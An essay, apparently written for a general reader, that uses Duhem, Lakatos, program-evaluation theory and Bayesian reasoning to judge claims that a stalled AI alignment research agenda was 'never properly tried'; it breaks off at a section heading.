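# The "never properly tried" defence of stalled AI alignment research agendas

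## What the defence claims and the ideas needed to judge it

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. Researchers disagree about how to achieve this, and much of the field is divided into research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work with its own problems and methods, organised around a core idea, which is a claim about how to make AI systems safe that the agenda's supporters will not give up.

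A research agenda can stall without anyone showing that its core idea is false. Papers come out less often, the problems it set out to solve stay open, researchers take other jobs and funders stop renewing grants. Supporters then often say that nobody has properly tried the agenda. This defence takes three forms.

The funding appeal is the claim that an agenda stalled for lack of money, computing power or staff. A supporter might say, "Four people on one-year grants worked on this, and they could never afford to test it on a large model." The team appeal is the claim that the wrong people worked on it: "Programmers took it up, and the problem needed mathematicians." The timing appeal is the claim that critics are judging the agenda too early: "This is a twenty-year project and you want results in year five." Supporters often make two or three of these appeals at once. In each, they claim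 that the agenda has not had an adequate trial, meaning an attempt with enough money, skill and time that the core idea, if true, would probably have shown results.

### The logic of the defence

Take an invented agenda. Its core idea is that people can read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, reliably enough to catch a harmful goal before the system acts on it. In 2021 its founders promised that by 2025 they would have a tool able to find a goal that someone had deliberately planted in a mid-sized model. By the end of 2025 there was no such tool. Write H for the core idea, A for the claim that the trial was adequate, and R for results by the promised date:

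1. If H and A, then R.
2. Not R.
3. Therefore, not both H and A.

The argument is valid (logicians call the pattern *modus tollens*), but it shows only that the core idea is false, the trial was inadequate, or both. Critics conclude that the idea is false, while defenders always blame the trial, which is not yet a fallacy. Strictly, line 1 should read "then probably R", since an adequate trial of a true idea can still fail through bad luck. With that change, a failure lowers our confidence that the idea is true and the trial was adequate, rather than refuting it, and we still have to choose which of the two to doubt.

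The strength of the defence depends largely on how a defender reaches "not A", the claim that the trial was inadequate. One way is to compare the grant sizes, number of people and computing time with an estimate of what the work required. The other is to start from H and reason that, since the idea is right and there are no results, the trial must have been inadequate. This argument is also valid, but it assumes the point in dispute and could be made after any failure, whatever the budget. Few people would state it so openly, but a reader can recognise it when a budget doubles, no results follow, and the defenders give the same explanation as before.

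Winning the argument about A would also help the defender less than it may seem. If the trial was hopelessly inadequate, its failure is poor evidence against H, but it isn't evidence for H either.

The choice in line 3 is an example of a much more general problem that the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century. A theory hardly ever implies anything observable without auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction never shows which premise is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) illustrates this with Newton. An astronomer cannot use his three laws of motion and his law of gravity to predict what will appear in the night sky until she adds the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies there. If the prediction fails, she may revise the laws or the list of bodies.

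Two episodes from astronomy in the same entry show how little logic helps with that decision. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the course of a year. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, nobody could observe this shift. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 better telescopes and measuring techniques revealed the shift. Newton's theory gave the wrong motion for the planet Mercury unless some unseen body was disturbing its orbit. Astronomers knew this for decades and kept the theory, but there was no such body, and Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. The core of Copernicus's theory was sound and had been inadequately tried because the instruments were too weak, whereas the core of Newton's was wrong. Before the outcomes were known, astronomers faced the same logical situation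 in both cases.

The invented agenda also relies on the auxiliary assumptions that goals exist inside a model in a form that a tool could pick out, and that finding a planted goal is a fair test for finding one that arose in training. "The trial was adequate" is therefore one of several assumptions, and usually nobody has written them all down. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, remarked that the list of premises behind a real prediction ends in an "etc.", and that scientists often state the premise at fault only after the prediction has failed. Funding appeals come about in much the same way. The founders of an agenda rarely write "provided we have at least forty people" into their first paper, and when the condition is stated only afterwards, it is hard to tell whether it was there all along.

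### Lakatos on when to keep a core idea

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Duhem's argument raised the right problem but left it unsolved. He wanted to say when it is reasonable to keep a theory after some of its predictions have failed. He started from Karl Popper's view that scientists should state in advance what would make them give up a theory, and should not rescue a refuted theory with an assumption made up for the purpose. Lakatos replied that by this standard scientists should have rejected all their best theories immediately, since every one of them faced known counterexamples from the start.

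Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, which for an alignment agenda is the core idea. Around the hard core is a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which researchers revise so that they can keep the core. A programme also has two sets of working rules. The negative heuristic forbids researchers to count a failed prediction against the hard core, so they have to change something in the belt. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt, with hints about which simplifications to replace and in what order.

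Lakatos explained the positive heuristic through the way Newton built up his model of the solar system. Newton began with one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out, so he let the sun and the planet both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, which did not yet attract one another, and after that he replaced the points with solid balls. The mathematics of the balls was hard enough to delay the *Principia* by more than a decade. Spinning balls came next, and then planets that pull on each other. Hardly any of these changes answered an awkward observation. Newton knew that his early models were false, and he knew more or less what would replace them. (Lakatos's histories are tidied up, which his critics held against him, so the neat order deserves some suspicion.)

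If an agenda has a positive heuristic, its supporters can explain why the present results are poor and what they will work on next, but if it has only a negative heuristic, they can only refuse to give up the core.

Refusal alone would protect astrology as well as it protects physics, so Lakatos added two conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts facts that the earlier versions did not, and that nobody would have expected from a rival programme or from common knowledge. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if its revisions predict nothing new or its new predictions keep failing.

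Halley's comet was one of Lakatos's favourite examples of progress. Halley used Newton's mechanics and observations of part of the comet's path to predict correctly when and where it would return. Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had made bold predictions, such as that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When these predictions failed, they explained each failure without predicting anything new.

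These conditions are looser than they sound. A programme must keep making new predictions, but Lakatos asked only that some of them succeed now and then, and he admitted that this left room for dogmatic adherence to a programme. He also set no deadline, and a degenerating programme can always recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody can use a standard with no time limit to decide when to stop.

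### Assumptions about the world and assumptions about the effort

"Nobody properly tried it" looks like a textbook revision of the protective belt, because it keeps the core idea and drops an auxiliary assumption. But it differs in an important way from most of Lakatos's examples, as an imaginary case from his lectures shows.

Suppose a planet strays slightly from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian keeps the theory and proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on the first one. He calculates where it must be and has a bigger telescope built to look for it. If the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, calculates the cloud's position, and sends up a satellite to detect it. If the satellite records no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. To Popper, this would look like a refusal to accept refutation.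 Lakatos counted it as progress in content, because with every revision the Newtonian made a new and definite claim about the solar system and gave others a particular place to look, where they might discover something new, such as the dust cloud.

The Newtonian's assumptions describe the world, whereas appeals such as "We had four people and needed forty" describe the effort and make no claim about AI systems. In the invented alignment agenda, a revision of the Newtonian kind would be that a model's goals are spread over many parts of the network, so a tool that examines one part at a time will miss them. Someone can test that claim by building a tool that examines the parts jointly, and the claim may look wrong within months.

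The claim that an agenda was never properly tried can defend any agenda, including two whose core ideas contradict each other. By contrast, a proposed unseen planet with a calculated mass and orbit helps only the theory whose calculations required it. The claim is also expensive to test. The direct test of "we needed forty people" is to hire forty people, so a critic has to grant the request to find out whether it was justified. Until someone does, the agenda's supporters can keep making the claim without risk of being proved wrong.

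Part of the claim that an agenda was never properly tried is unusually easy to check, because budgets and staff lists show how much effort it received. They don't show how much effort it would have needed if its core idea were true. The defender has to supply that figure, along with some sign that should appear before that much effort has been made. Until then, the claim is hardly testable.

Explanations that blame the world and explanations that blame the effort are also harder to separate than the planet example suggests. Lakatos discussed a programme whose supporters blamed the effort for most of a century. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers (taking hydrogen as one). Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout knew of many such exceptions and blamed impure samples. His followers tried to purify the elements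 and overturned one accepted method of purification after another. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, replied at once that Stas's experiments were excellent but that imperfect experimental methods might still explain the discrepancy, which is very nearly the defence that nobody has properly tried it.

Prout's followers were right that the samples contained something hidden, but they were using the wrong methods to find it. Natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms that have different weights but behave alike in chemical reactions, so chemical purification could not have separated them. Only physical methods could, an insight that came from Ernest Rutherford's school after 1910 as a by-product of other work. With more money for chemical purification, Prout's followers could have produced purer samples, but the measured atomic weight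 would still have been 35.5.

Lakatos took the story to show that there was never a reason to eliminate Prout's programme. That is easier to say in hindsight. A chemist planning the next ten years in 1870 could see decades of partial successes but no sign of the missing idea, and Lakatos himself thought it inevitable that most scientists would drop a programme at such a point. Still, Prout's followers had a stronger case than someone who only appeals for funding. They said impurities were spoiling the trials and then removed impurities, which would have been worth doing even if Prout had been mistaken.

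### Theory failure and implementation failure

Evaluators of social programmes face the same ambiguity and have useful terms for it. In *Evaluating Educational Programs*, the sociologist Edward Suchman (1969) described a programme as working in two steps. The programme's activity should change some causal process, and that change should produce the desired effect. If the first step fails, the result is what he called "program failure" and later writers mostly call implementation failure. If the first step succeeds but the effect does not follow, the result is theory failure. One of his examples is an obesity clinic, which is meant to reduce heart disease by making people lose weight. If nobody at the clinic loses weight, its records can't help to show whether weight loss reduces heart disease.

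Funnell and Rogers work through a simpler case in *The Essence of Program Theory*. A programme based on the saying about an apple a day gives each participant seven apples a week, while a control group goes on a waiting list. The evaluators measure everyone's health carefully and find no difference between the groups. Apples may not improve health, the participants may not have eaten them, or the apples may have been too small or unripe. However good they are, health measurements cannot distinguish these explanations, because they record only the outcome.

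The remedy is to write down how the programme is supposed to work and to measure each step. Suppose the theory is that people who receive apples will eat them, that eating them raises vitamin C levels, and that more vitamin C improves health. Then the same disappointing result can come about in four ways:

| Apples delivered | Apples eaten | Vitamin C raised | Health improved | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
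| No | No | No | No | Implementation failure |
| Yes | No | No | No | Failure to engage the participants |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Theory failure, early in the chain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure, late in the chain |

Funnell and Rogers describe implementation failure as "not done right" and theory failure as "done right but still did not work". All three appeals are claims of implementation failure. In the apple example, this is equivalent to saying that the apples never arrived, and an evaluator would ask to see the delivery records.

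Three complications carry over to research agendas, and the first is the dose. In the last row of the table, the programme seems to have had a fair trial, but Funnell and Rogers accept that vitamin C may have risen too little to matter. A defender of apples can accept every measurement and still ask for fourteen apples a week. The table cannot settle whether that request is justified, because the definition of "enough" has to come from the theory of how vitamin C works. The funding appeal has the same structure, so the table cannot settle it either.

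The size of the effort may also be part of the theory. Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, argued that every programme rests on a chain of assumptions and that an evaluation should find out which of them fail. For a scheme that trains disadvantaged young people for jobs, she listed more than a dozen, from their hearing about the scheme to employers hiring them and their staying in work. When she did the same for a group of community anti-poverty initiatives, the first assumption she found was that limited funds, roughly half a million dollars per community per year, can make an impact. If such an initiative fails because that was too little money, part of its theory has failed. Likewise, if the founders of an alignment agenda raised money by saying that a handful of clever people could solve the problem cheaply, they cannot later blame a shortage of people and money and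 still call the plan sound.

The last complication is that the theory may itself cause an implementation failure. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, adopted Suchman's diagram but objected to stopping at a verdict of program failure. They argued that when a programme does not influence the process it was meant to, that is itself a reason to question the theory behind it. Among other studies, they reviewed one of patients returning from state mental hospitals to a Florida county where thirty-three organisations had set up a programme to coordinate their care. The evaluators compared the county with a similar one that had no coordinator. In the coordinated county, 71.9% of patients received services from community agencies, against 91.7% in the other. Only 36.3% had their first contact within a month of leaving hospital, against 81.3%, and 46.9% went back to hospital,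 against 38.5%.

On Suchman's diagram this is a program failure, since the patients did not get the coordinated care that was supposed to help them. A defender could say that coordinated care remains untried. But the programme's theory included the claim that a coordinating body would get care to more patients, and that claim did badly. (It was one comparison of two counties, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap.)

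Something similar can happen to a research agenda. Suppose several competent groups have looked at its core idea over the years and none has managed to turn it into an experiment. Its defenders can truthfully say that nobody has run the decisive test, and they may blame bad luck with funders or a shortage of the right people. The idea may also be too vague to test, in which case the lack of a test results from the idea itself and counts against it.

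## Stating the core idea, the trial it needed and what the excuse predicts

To find out whether an untested idea is too vague to test, someone judging the defence has some writing to do before she weighs any evidence. She writes down what the core idea claims, then what an adequate trial of it needed, and then what the defenders' excuse predicts that people did not already know. (An excuse, here, is any explanation of a failure that spares the core idea. Some excuses are correct.)

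### Writing the core idea as a claim

When stated in a single sentence, many alignment ideas claim only that something exists, such as a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings or a training method that keeps a system honest as it becomes more capable. No finite number of failed methods can refute such a claim, because the next method may still work.

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, gave the example of the alchemists' claim that some substance can turn all metals into gold. Alchemists looked for this substance, the philosopher's stone, for centuries. Each failure showed only that one more powder was not the stone, so no search ever refuted the claim. Hardly anyone believes it now, because it conflicts with what chemists later concluded, that gold, lead and the other metals are separate elements that no chemical reaction turns into one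 another. Lakatos discussed a rule under which scientists may reject a claim that no observation could contradict, if it clashes with a theory that has done well in tests of its own.

So a defender who says that nobody has shown an idea to be unworkable has said very little, since alchemists could have said the same about alchemy.

Existence claims also look more testable than they are, because a success would settle them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper objected on these grounds to philosophers who called a statement meaningful if someone could in principle verify it. By their standard, "unicorns exist" counts as scientific because capturing one unicorn would prove it, even though no number of failed searches would disprove it. A defender makes the same kind of claim when he says, "Of course our idea is testable. When we have the tool, you will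 see it work."

Much depends on the logical form of the sentence, as three versions of a claim about goal-reading tools show:

| Form of the claim | Example | Could one case prove it? | Could one case refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some method works | Some tool finds the planted goal in this model | Yes | No |
| This method always works | This tool finds the planted goal in every mid-sized model | No | Yes |
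| Every system has some method that works | For every model, some tool finds its goals | No | No |

Lakatos's example of the form in the last row was "All metals have a solvent". Failing to dissolve a metal doesn't refute this claim, since the chemist may have missed the right solvent, and dissolving one metal doesn't show that the next has a solvent. Alignment researchers easily end up making claims of this form because they want methods for every future system and don't yet know which methods will work.

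People have some choice about the form of a core idea, as Lakatos pointed out with a claim from Descartes's physics. Descartes's followers could say that every natural process has a clockwork mechanism in it somewhere, and then they could always reply to a counterexample that the mechanism was hidden. If they said instead that every natural process is a clockwork, a single process that is not a clockwork would contradict them, provided that the scientists of the day had some way to recognise such a process.

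The invented agenda's core idea would be riskier if it named the method and the standard: "When trainers plant a goal in a mid-sized model, the same few internal components change, whatever the goal is, and a tool that examines them will find the goal in at least eight models out of ten." If the tool finds the goal in only three out of ten, the claim is wrong. Limiting the search also makes the idea riskier. "One of these four designs will do it" is still an existence claim, but four failures would refute it.

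Supporters may rightly object that the rewritten sentence is only one version of their idea. Lakatos judged ideas that no observation can contradict by what they led to, rather than rejecting them all. Newton's gravity seemed to act across empty space with no mechanism, which seemed to contradict Descartes's view that the universe works like clockwork, with parts moving each other by contact. Newton himself and several French physicists tried to find a hidden mechanism that worked by contact. If their attempts had produced new facts, Lakatos would have counted Descartes's idea as good science, even if it was irrefutable. They produced none, and he dismissed the whole effort as a linguistic exercise.

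The judge should therefore state the core idea in one sentence and the version on trial in another, with a date beside the version. A failure counts directly against the version tried. No single failure refutes the core idea, but a long run of failed versions begins to count against it. The judge should also ask a supporter to approve the wording, because critics can easily write down a silly version of an idea and refute that instead.

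### Writing down what the trial needed

The judge should list the money, skills and time that the trial needed, and the intermediate results it should have produced. She should take these only from documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, such as research proposals, founding papers, grant applications and job advertisements. Once everyone knows that an agenda failed with $3 million of funding, a defender can say that it needed $30 million, and a critic can say that $1 million would have been plenty.

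Suppose the records of the invented agenda look like this:

| | Founders' proposal, 2021 | What happened, 2021–2025 | Supporters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $3 million | $2.8 million | At least $30 million |
| Staff | Six researchers, two with experience of training large models | Six researchers, two with that experience | Forty researchers |
| Time | Four years | Four years | Fifteen years |
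| Early sign | By the end of 2022, a tool finds a planted goal in a toy model | In mid-2023 a tool did so, but only when the researchers knew which goal to look for | None named |

By the founders' own figures, this was very nearly an adequate trial. Supporters may answer that the founders were far too optimistic, and they may be right, since people often underestimate how long research takes. But supporters now want ten times the money, without giving a reason for the figure or naming any early sign a donor could use to judge whether the money was helping.

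Now suppose that a donor gives the $30 million, nothing comes of it, and supporters raise the figure to $100 million. They are now claiming that the idea would work with some sum of money. This is another existence claim, like the one about the alchemists' powders, and each failure rules out only the sum that was spent. The change also ruins the argument that made the failure informative. Its first premise was that a true core idea and an adequate trial would probably give results. If "adequate" just means "large enough to give results", the premise is true by definition, and we can learn nothing about the idea from a failure at any budget.

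Honest people revise their estimates, and a judge should allow that, but she can ask where the new figure comes from. Suppose the team expected its tool to need examples from 50 specially trained models, then discovered in 2023 that it needed about 2,000. At $10,000 a model, the cost of the examples rises from $500,000 to $20 million, and anyone can check both numbers. The revision also implies that the tool should do a little better with 200 models than with 100, and better again with 400. The team could test this before asking for $20 million.

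Critics have to accept the old documents too. If a critic wrote in 2021 that six people were too few for this work, he can't say in 2026 that the trial was generous. His old complaint is good evidence for the defence, because he had no motive to excuse a failure that hadn't happened yet.

All this is less demanding for founders than Popper's requirement that scientists name in advance a result that would make them give up their theory. Lakatos thought some Newtonians would have been unable to name one, just as some Marxists were. An agenda's founders may be unable to as well, but they can usually say how many people they want to hire, and any who have applied for a grant have already had to.

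The judge also has to read the records to the end. Lakatos recalled that the physicist Ampère claimed, in the title of his book on electrodynamics, to have deduced his theory unequivocally from experiment. Near the end, Ampère admitted that he had never performed some of the experiments and that nobody had yet built the instruments for them. The judge may need to check a summary against the full record in the same way, whether it says "we tested the approach on large models" or "we never had the chance" to test it.

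The early documents often contain little detail, so defenders can keep suggesting things that the trial lacked. Lakatos described how scientists deal with a similar problem. Many theories yield a prediction only if nothing else interferes, which nobody can observe directly. But scientists can test for particular things that might have interfered, and if they rule out most of them, the assumption that nothing interfered becomes more credible. Someone judging whether a trial was adequate can do the same. If defenders suggest that the team lacked computing power, the logs may show that its machines stood idle for a third of the time. If they suggest that it lacked someone who could train large models, the staff list may show two such people. Defenders can always suggest another deficiency, but each one that the records rule out makes the next less persuasive.

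### Conditions that nobody can meet

Sometimes a defender states the conditions for a proper trial clearly, but nobody could ever meet them. The English essayist Chesterton came close to this when he defended the medieval Church in *What's Wrong With The World*. He complained that people treat a defeated cause as a disproved one, and wrote that the Christian ideal had been "found difficult; and left untried".

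His chapter contains versions of the team appeal and the timing appeal. Chesterton wrote that if the Church failed, it was largely the fault of churchmen, and that the Prussians had hardly had time to become Catholics before the Reformation came and they were told to be Protestants. He also wrote that an adequate trial required a common scheme of life and thought across Europe.

Chesterton was right that a defeat is not a disproof. He also conceded that nobody can say for certain whether a supreme Church would have cured society, since the Church never was supreme. But as he put it, "That which was prevented is always impregnable", which is the same problem as with the philosopher's stone. If someone says that the Young Pretender, who failed to win the British throne in 1746, would have made England happy, the claim is hard to answer, as Chesterton noted, but it is equally hard to give any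 reason to believe it.

An alignment agenda is a plan as well as an idea, and its founders propose that researchers should carry it out with the abilities and budgets they have. Honesty can be right even if most people find it too hard, but a plan that is too difficult to start has a flaw. Suppose defenders say that a fair trial would need five hundred mathematicians of the very highest ability, working for thirty years while every company in the world stops building stronger systems. The core idea may still be true, but defenders who say "nobody tried it" are then describing a defect in the plan.

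This argument needs care, because a trial that is impossible now may become possible later. Copernicus's theory required a yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, which instruments could detect only centuries later. The judge should therefore ask who could meet the condition, roughly when, and whether a smaller trial possible today would show anything. If defenders can answer these questions, they have a plan with an expensive last stage.

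### What the excuse predicts: Neptune and Vulcan

Blaming a failure on a lack of money can be good science. In Lakatos's story of the straying planet, the Newtonian needed research grants for his telescope and his satellite, but he could say what each grant should reveal. Researchers seeking funds for an alignment agenda can also say what the money should reveal, and two real episodes from astronomy show how much such predictions prove.

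William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the 1840s astronomers knew that it strayed from the path calculated from Newton's theory. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. John Couch Adams in England reached the same idea independently. Le Verrier calculated the planet's position from the size and direction of the deviations and sent it to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle looked on the night the letter arrived, in September 1846, and found Neptune within one degree of that position.

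Mercury's orbit didn't match predictions either. The point where it comes closest to the Sun shifts over time, and in 1859 Le Verrier reported that it was shifting about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. He proposed the same kind of explanation, an unseen planet or a group of small bodies between Mercury and the Sun. The supposed planet was called Vulcan. A French country doctor reported that he had seen it cross the face of the Sun, and others looked for it during eclipses. There were several sightings over the years, but none was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained the extra motion without an unseen planet.

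The same man used the same theory to make the same kind of excuse for Uranus and for Mercury, and he was right only about Uranus. Both excuses were still legitimate, because each made a new prediction about the solar system that astronomers knew where to check. A legitimate excuse for a stalled research agenda also makes a new prediction that someone can check. An excuse that does this deserves a test, but somebody still has to run it.

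Vulcan also shows that some predictions are harder to refute than others. Galle found Neptune in one night. But a planet as close to the Sun as Vulcan would be lost in the glare most of the time, so an astronomer who saw nothing could always blame poor conditions. This is partly why the question of Vulcan stayed open for decades. A judge should ask a defender in advance what a negative result would look like and whether he would accept it.

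Marxism was Lakatos's example of the opposite. Besides their failed prediction about the first socialist revolution, Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer in absolute terms, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. When living standards rose, Marxists explained this with a theory of imperialism. They also explained the risings in East Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, the events in Prague in 1968, and the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. Lakatos charged that they "cooked up" all these explanations after the event to protect the theory.

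The problem cannot just be that the Marxists explained their failures afterwards, since nobody can explain a failure before it happens. Le Verrier also proposed his planet only after Uranus had strayed. But his explanation led to something nobody had yet seen, whereas on Lakatos's account the Marxists' explanations stopped once they had covered the awkward fact. This may be unfair to Marxists, since a theory of imperialism might well imply something new about colonies or wars, and Lakatos was not a neutral judge. He had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary and became a dedicated opponent of Marxism in Britain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a standard for science that Soviet Marxism would fail. People who doubt his example can still use the standard.

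### The rule in alignment terms

A legitimate funding appeal for a stalled alignment agenda has roughly this form: "With ten more researchers, we would get result X within two years." X should be a result that critics expect never to see, however many people work on the agenda. This follows Popper's advice in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* to test a new theory on predictions that the current theory does not imply, and especially on those it contradicts. Here, the critics' view that the core idea is false takes the place of the current theory. Promising "more progress" is not enough, because ten more people will write more papers whether or not the core idea is true.

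Supporters of the invented agenda might say, "With ten more researchers, three of whom have trained large models, we will have a tool within two years that finds the planted goal in at least eight of ten mid-sized models. Another group will choose each goal from a list of twenty and keep its choice secret." Guessing would get about one goal in twenty right, so a score of eight out of ten would clearly not be luck. A critic who thinks that models contain no readable goal expects a score close to guessing. The supporters should also predict an earlier result, such as the same tool working on a toy model within eight months, so that a donor does not have to wait two years for the first evidence.

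If the tool finds only one goal out of ten, the staff-shortage excuse has failed, as the prediction of the planet Vulcan did. The core idea may survive, and supporters can propose another excuse, which may be just as legitimate. Lakatos set no limit on the number of attempts, but he did take their results into account. One of his examples was a theory of light and atoms that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed in 1924. It made many new predictions, all of which failed, so it met only half of his standard for progress. The same is true of an agenda whose excuses all make bold predictions that fail.

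Testing an excuse can take less time and money than granting the defender's request for a proper trial. Lakatos used "prediction" broadly enough to include facts about the past, and many excuses imply past facts that nobody has looked up. If a lack of staff held the agenda back, its records should contain experiments that the team designed but never had time to run, whereas if the core idea is at fault, they should contain experiments that the team ran properly and that failed. A judge can find out which in a few days of reading. The defender has to say what he expects the records to contain before she reads them, or he will find a way to make his excuse fit whatever is there.

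Critics should face the same test. "It failed because the idea is wrong" is also an explanation after the event, and it is more useful if it makes predictions. Suppose a critic says that goals are spread across too many components for a tool that examines only a few. That implies that better-funded tools of the same kind will also fail, and that tools that examine many components might succeed.

### Agendas that consist of mathematics

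Some alignment agendas consist of definitions and theorems and predict no observations, so their supporters cannot promise a tool that works on eight models out of ten. Lakatos faced this difficulty when he criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent decades building an inductive logic, a mathematical system for calculating how probable a theory is given the evidence.

In *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978), Lakatos began with a general warning. A successful programme always gives its researchers dozens of puzzles, some of which the programme itself has created. The researchers can become so busy with these that they stop asking how much of the original problem they have solved. This is not always bad, since people sometimes end up with a more interesting problem than the one they started from, and Lakatos called that progressive. In the extreme bad case, they solve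 only problems that they themselves created while working on the original one. He called that degenerating. (He noted that a programme in this state can survive almost any criticism.)

In Carnap's 1950 system, a universal law had a probability of zero in an infinite universe, however much evidence supported it. Carnap turned instead to the probability that the next observed case would fit the law, and a good deal of the later work dealt with technical questions about simple artificial languages. Lakatos thought that the original problem, how evidence supports scientific theories, had been lost along the way. *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken* defends Carnap, but the test is useful even if Carnap was the wrong target.

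Lakatos's earlier work on the history of mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, includes a problem that could be resolved either way. Mathematicians once conjectured that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners (V) minus the number of edges (E) plus the number of faces (F) is always 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). In Lakatos's imaginary classroom, students challenge the conjecture with unusual solids. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

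One response is to exclude solids with holes or tunnels. That saves the conjecture, but it throws out some solids for which the formula holds, and after enough exclusions the conjecture is only that the formula holds wherever it holds. The other response is to look for a more general rule that covers the counterexamples too, and mathematicians found one. For a solid with g tunnels, no hollow inside and no holes in its faces, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, which gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the picture frame. Finding this rule is a better problem than the original, and it came directly from the counterexamples.

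A mathematical alignment agenda can take either path. One hypothetical agenda sets out to describe an AI system that never resists being switched off. Its researchers prove that such a system is possible if it knows everything about its surroundings. When a colleague finds a counterexample, they restrict the theorem to systems with only two possible actions, and later to systems that attach no value to staying switched on. Each theorem is correct, but the last is close to a tautology, because it covers only systems that have no reason to resist.

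If this agenda stalls, its supporters may say that with five more mathematicians they would have solved Problem 12. They may well be right, but they have not said what solving Problem 12 would do for Problem 1. A better version would be: "Within three years we will have either a definition that also covers systems able to rewrite their own code, or a proof that no such definition exists." Mathematicians outside the agenda can check the proof, and either result would bear on the problem the agenda began with, even though this version predicts no observation.

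### The objection that all this is a matter of judgement

Supporters can reasonably object that people's judgements about which problems are interesting, which predictions are new and which budgets are adequate depend on what they already think of the agenda. Lakatos's own test for mathematical programmes depends on the word "interesting". The teacher in his imaginary classroom defends a proof that missed its target by pointing out that Columbus did not reach India but found something quite interesting. Supporters of any agenda that has drifted from its original goal can make the same defence.

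This objection is partly right. Lakatos thought that being scientific was a matter of degree, and no procedure will make a hostile reader and a friendly one agree about everything. But much of what the judge needs is easier to check than the objection suggests. Lakatos set two conditions for progress, that a revised theory makes new predictions and that some of them turn out true. Only the second may take an indefinite time to check. A reader can check the first at once, for an excuse as well as for a theory. A reader can see whether the defenders have said what success would be without knowing whether ten more researchers would achieve it. It also takes little judgement to see whether a budget figure dates from before or after the failure.

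For mathematical agendas, the judge can copy out the original problem in the founders' own words and note, for each later paper, whether its problem came from outside the agenda or from the previous paper. She can ask the authors for a short argument that leads from their latest theorem back to the original problem. If they can't supply one, that is informative regardless of the theorem's merits. She can also list the cases the original problem covered and mark those the latest theorem still covers. Like Columbus, supporters may have discovered something valuable other than what they set out to find, and they should say so. But people who paid for a solution to the original problem are entitled to know that it hasn't been found yet.

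It helps to have two people do this separately, one friendly to the agenda and one not. The complaint about judgement has little force where their notes agree, and any differences at least show them which line of which document they are arguing about. Lakatos saw nothing dishonest in sticking to a degenerating programme, but he thought honesty required its supporters to keep the record public. For a stalled agenda, that record would list, with dates, the excuses its supporters have made, what each one predicted and what happened afterwards.

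## How much a failed but inadequate trial should change one's mind

Each badly funded failure in such a record should count against the agenda, but less than a failure in a fair trial would. Critics often give it full weight, and defenders often ignore it. A short calculation shows that both are wrong, and roughly by how much.

### One failure

The judge needs three probabilities. Let p be her probability before the trial that the core idea is true, a the probability that the trial was adequate, and s the probability that an adequate trial succeeds if the core idea is true. Assume for now that a trial always fails if it is inadequate or the core idea is false.

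Imagine 200 agendas, 100 of them with a true core idea (p = 0.5), and suppose that a true idea succeeds in 80% of adequate trials (s = 0.8). If 90% of trials are adequate (a = 0.9), then 90 of the 100 true ideas get an adequate trial and 72 of those succeed. The other 28 true ideas fail, along with all 100 false ones. A judge who knows only that an agenda failed should therefore give its idea a probability of 28 in 128, or about 0.22, of being true. If only 20% of trials are adequate (a = 0.2), then 20 true ideas get an adequate trial and 16 succeed. That leaves 84 true ideas among 184 failures, which raises the probability to about 0.46.

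Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general formula. It is simplest in odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false). We multiply the old odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and divide by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. A true idea succeeds with probability a × s, so it fails with probability 1 − as. A false idea fails with probability 1. So after a failure:

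new odds = old odds × (1 − as)

In probabilities, the new value is p(1 − as) / (1 − pas).

A good excuse therefore greatly weakens the evidence from a failed trial, since a fall from 0.5 to 0.46 is small, but it cancels that evidence completely only if a is zero. A defender who claims that a is zero has to explain why anyone funded a trial that could not have worked. Because a and s appear in the formula only as a product, the judge doesn't have to settle whether a team was underfunded or unlucky if both explanations give the same chance of success.

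The two assumptions are not quite true, but relaxing them makes little difference. If one in ten inadequate trials of a true idea succeeds anyway, the figure falls from 0.46 to 0.43. If instead one false idea in ten seems to succeed, perhaps because a tool produced a good guess, it rises to 0.48.

### Several failures

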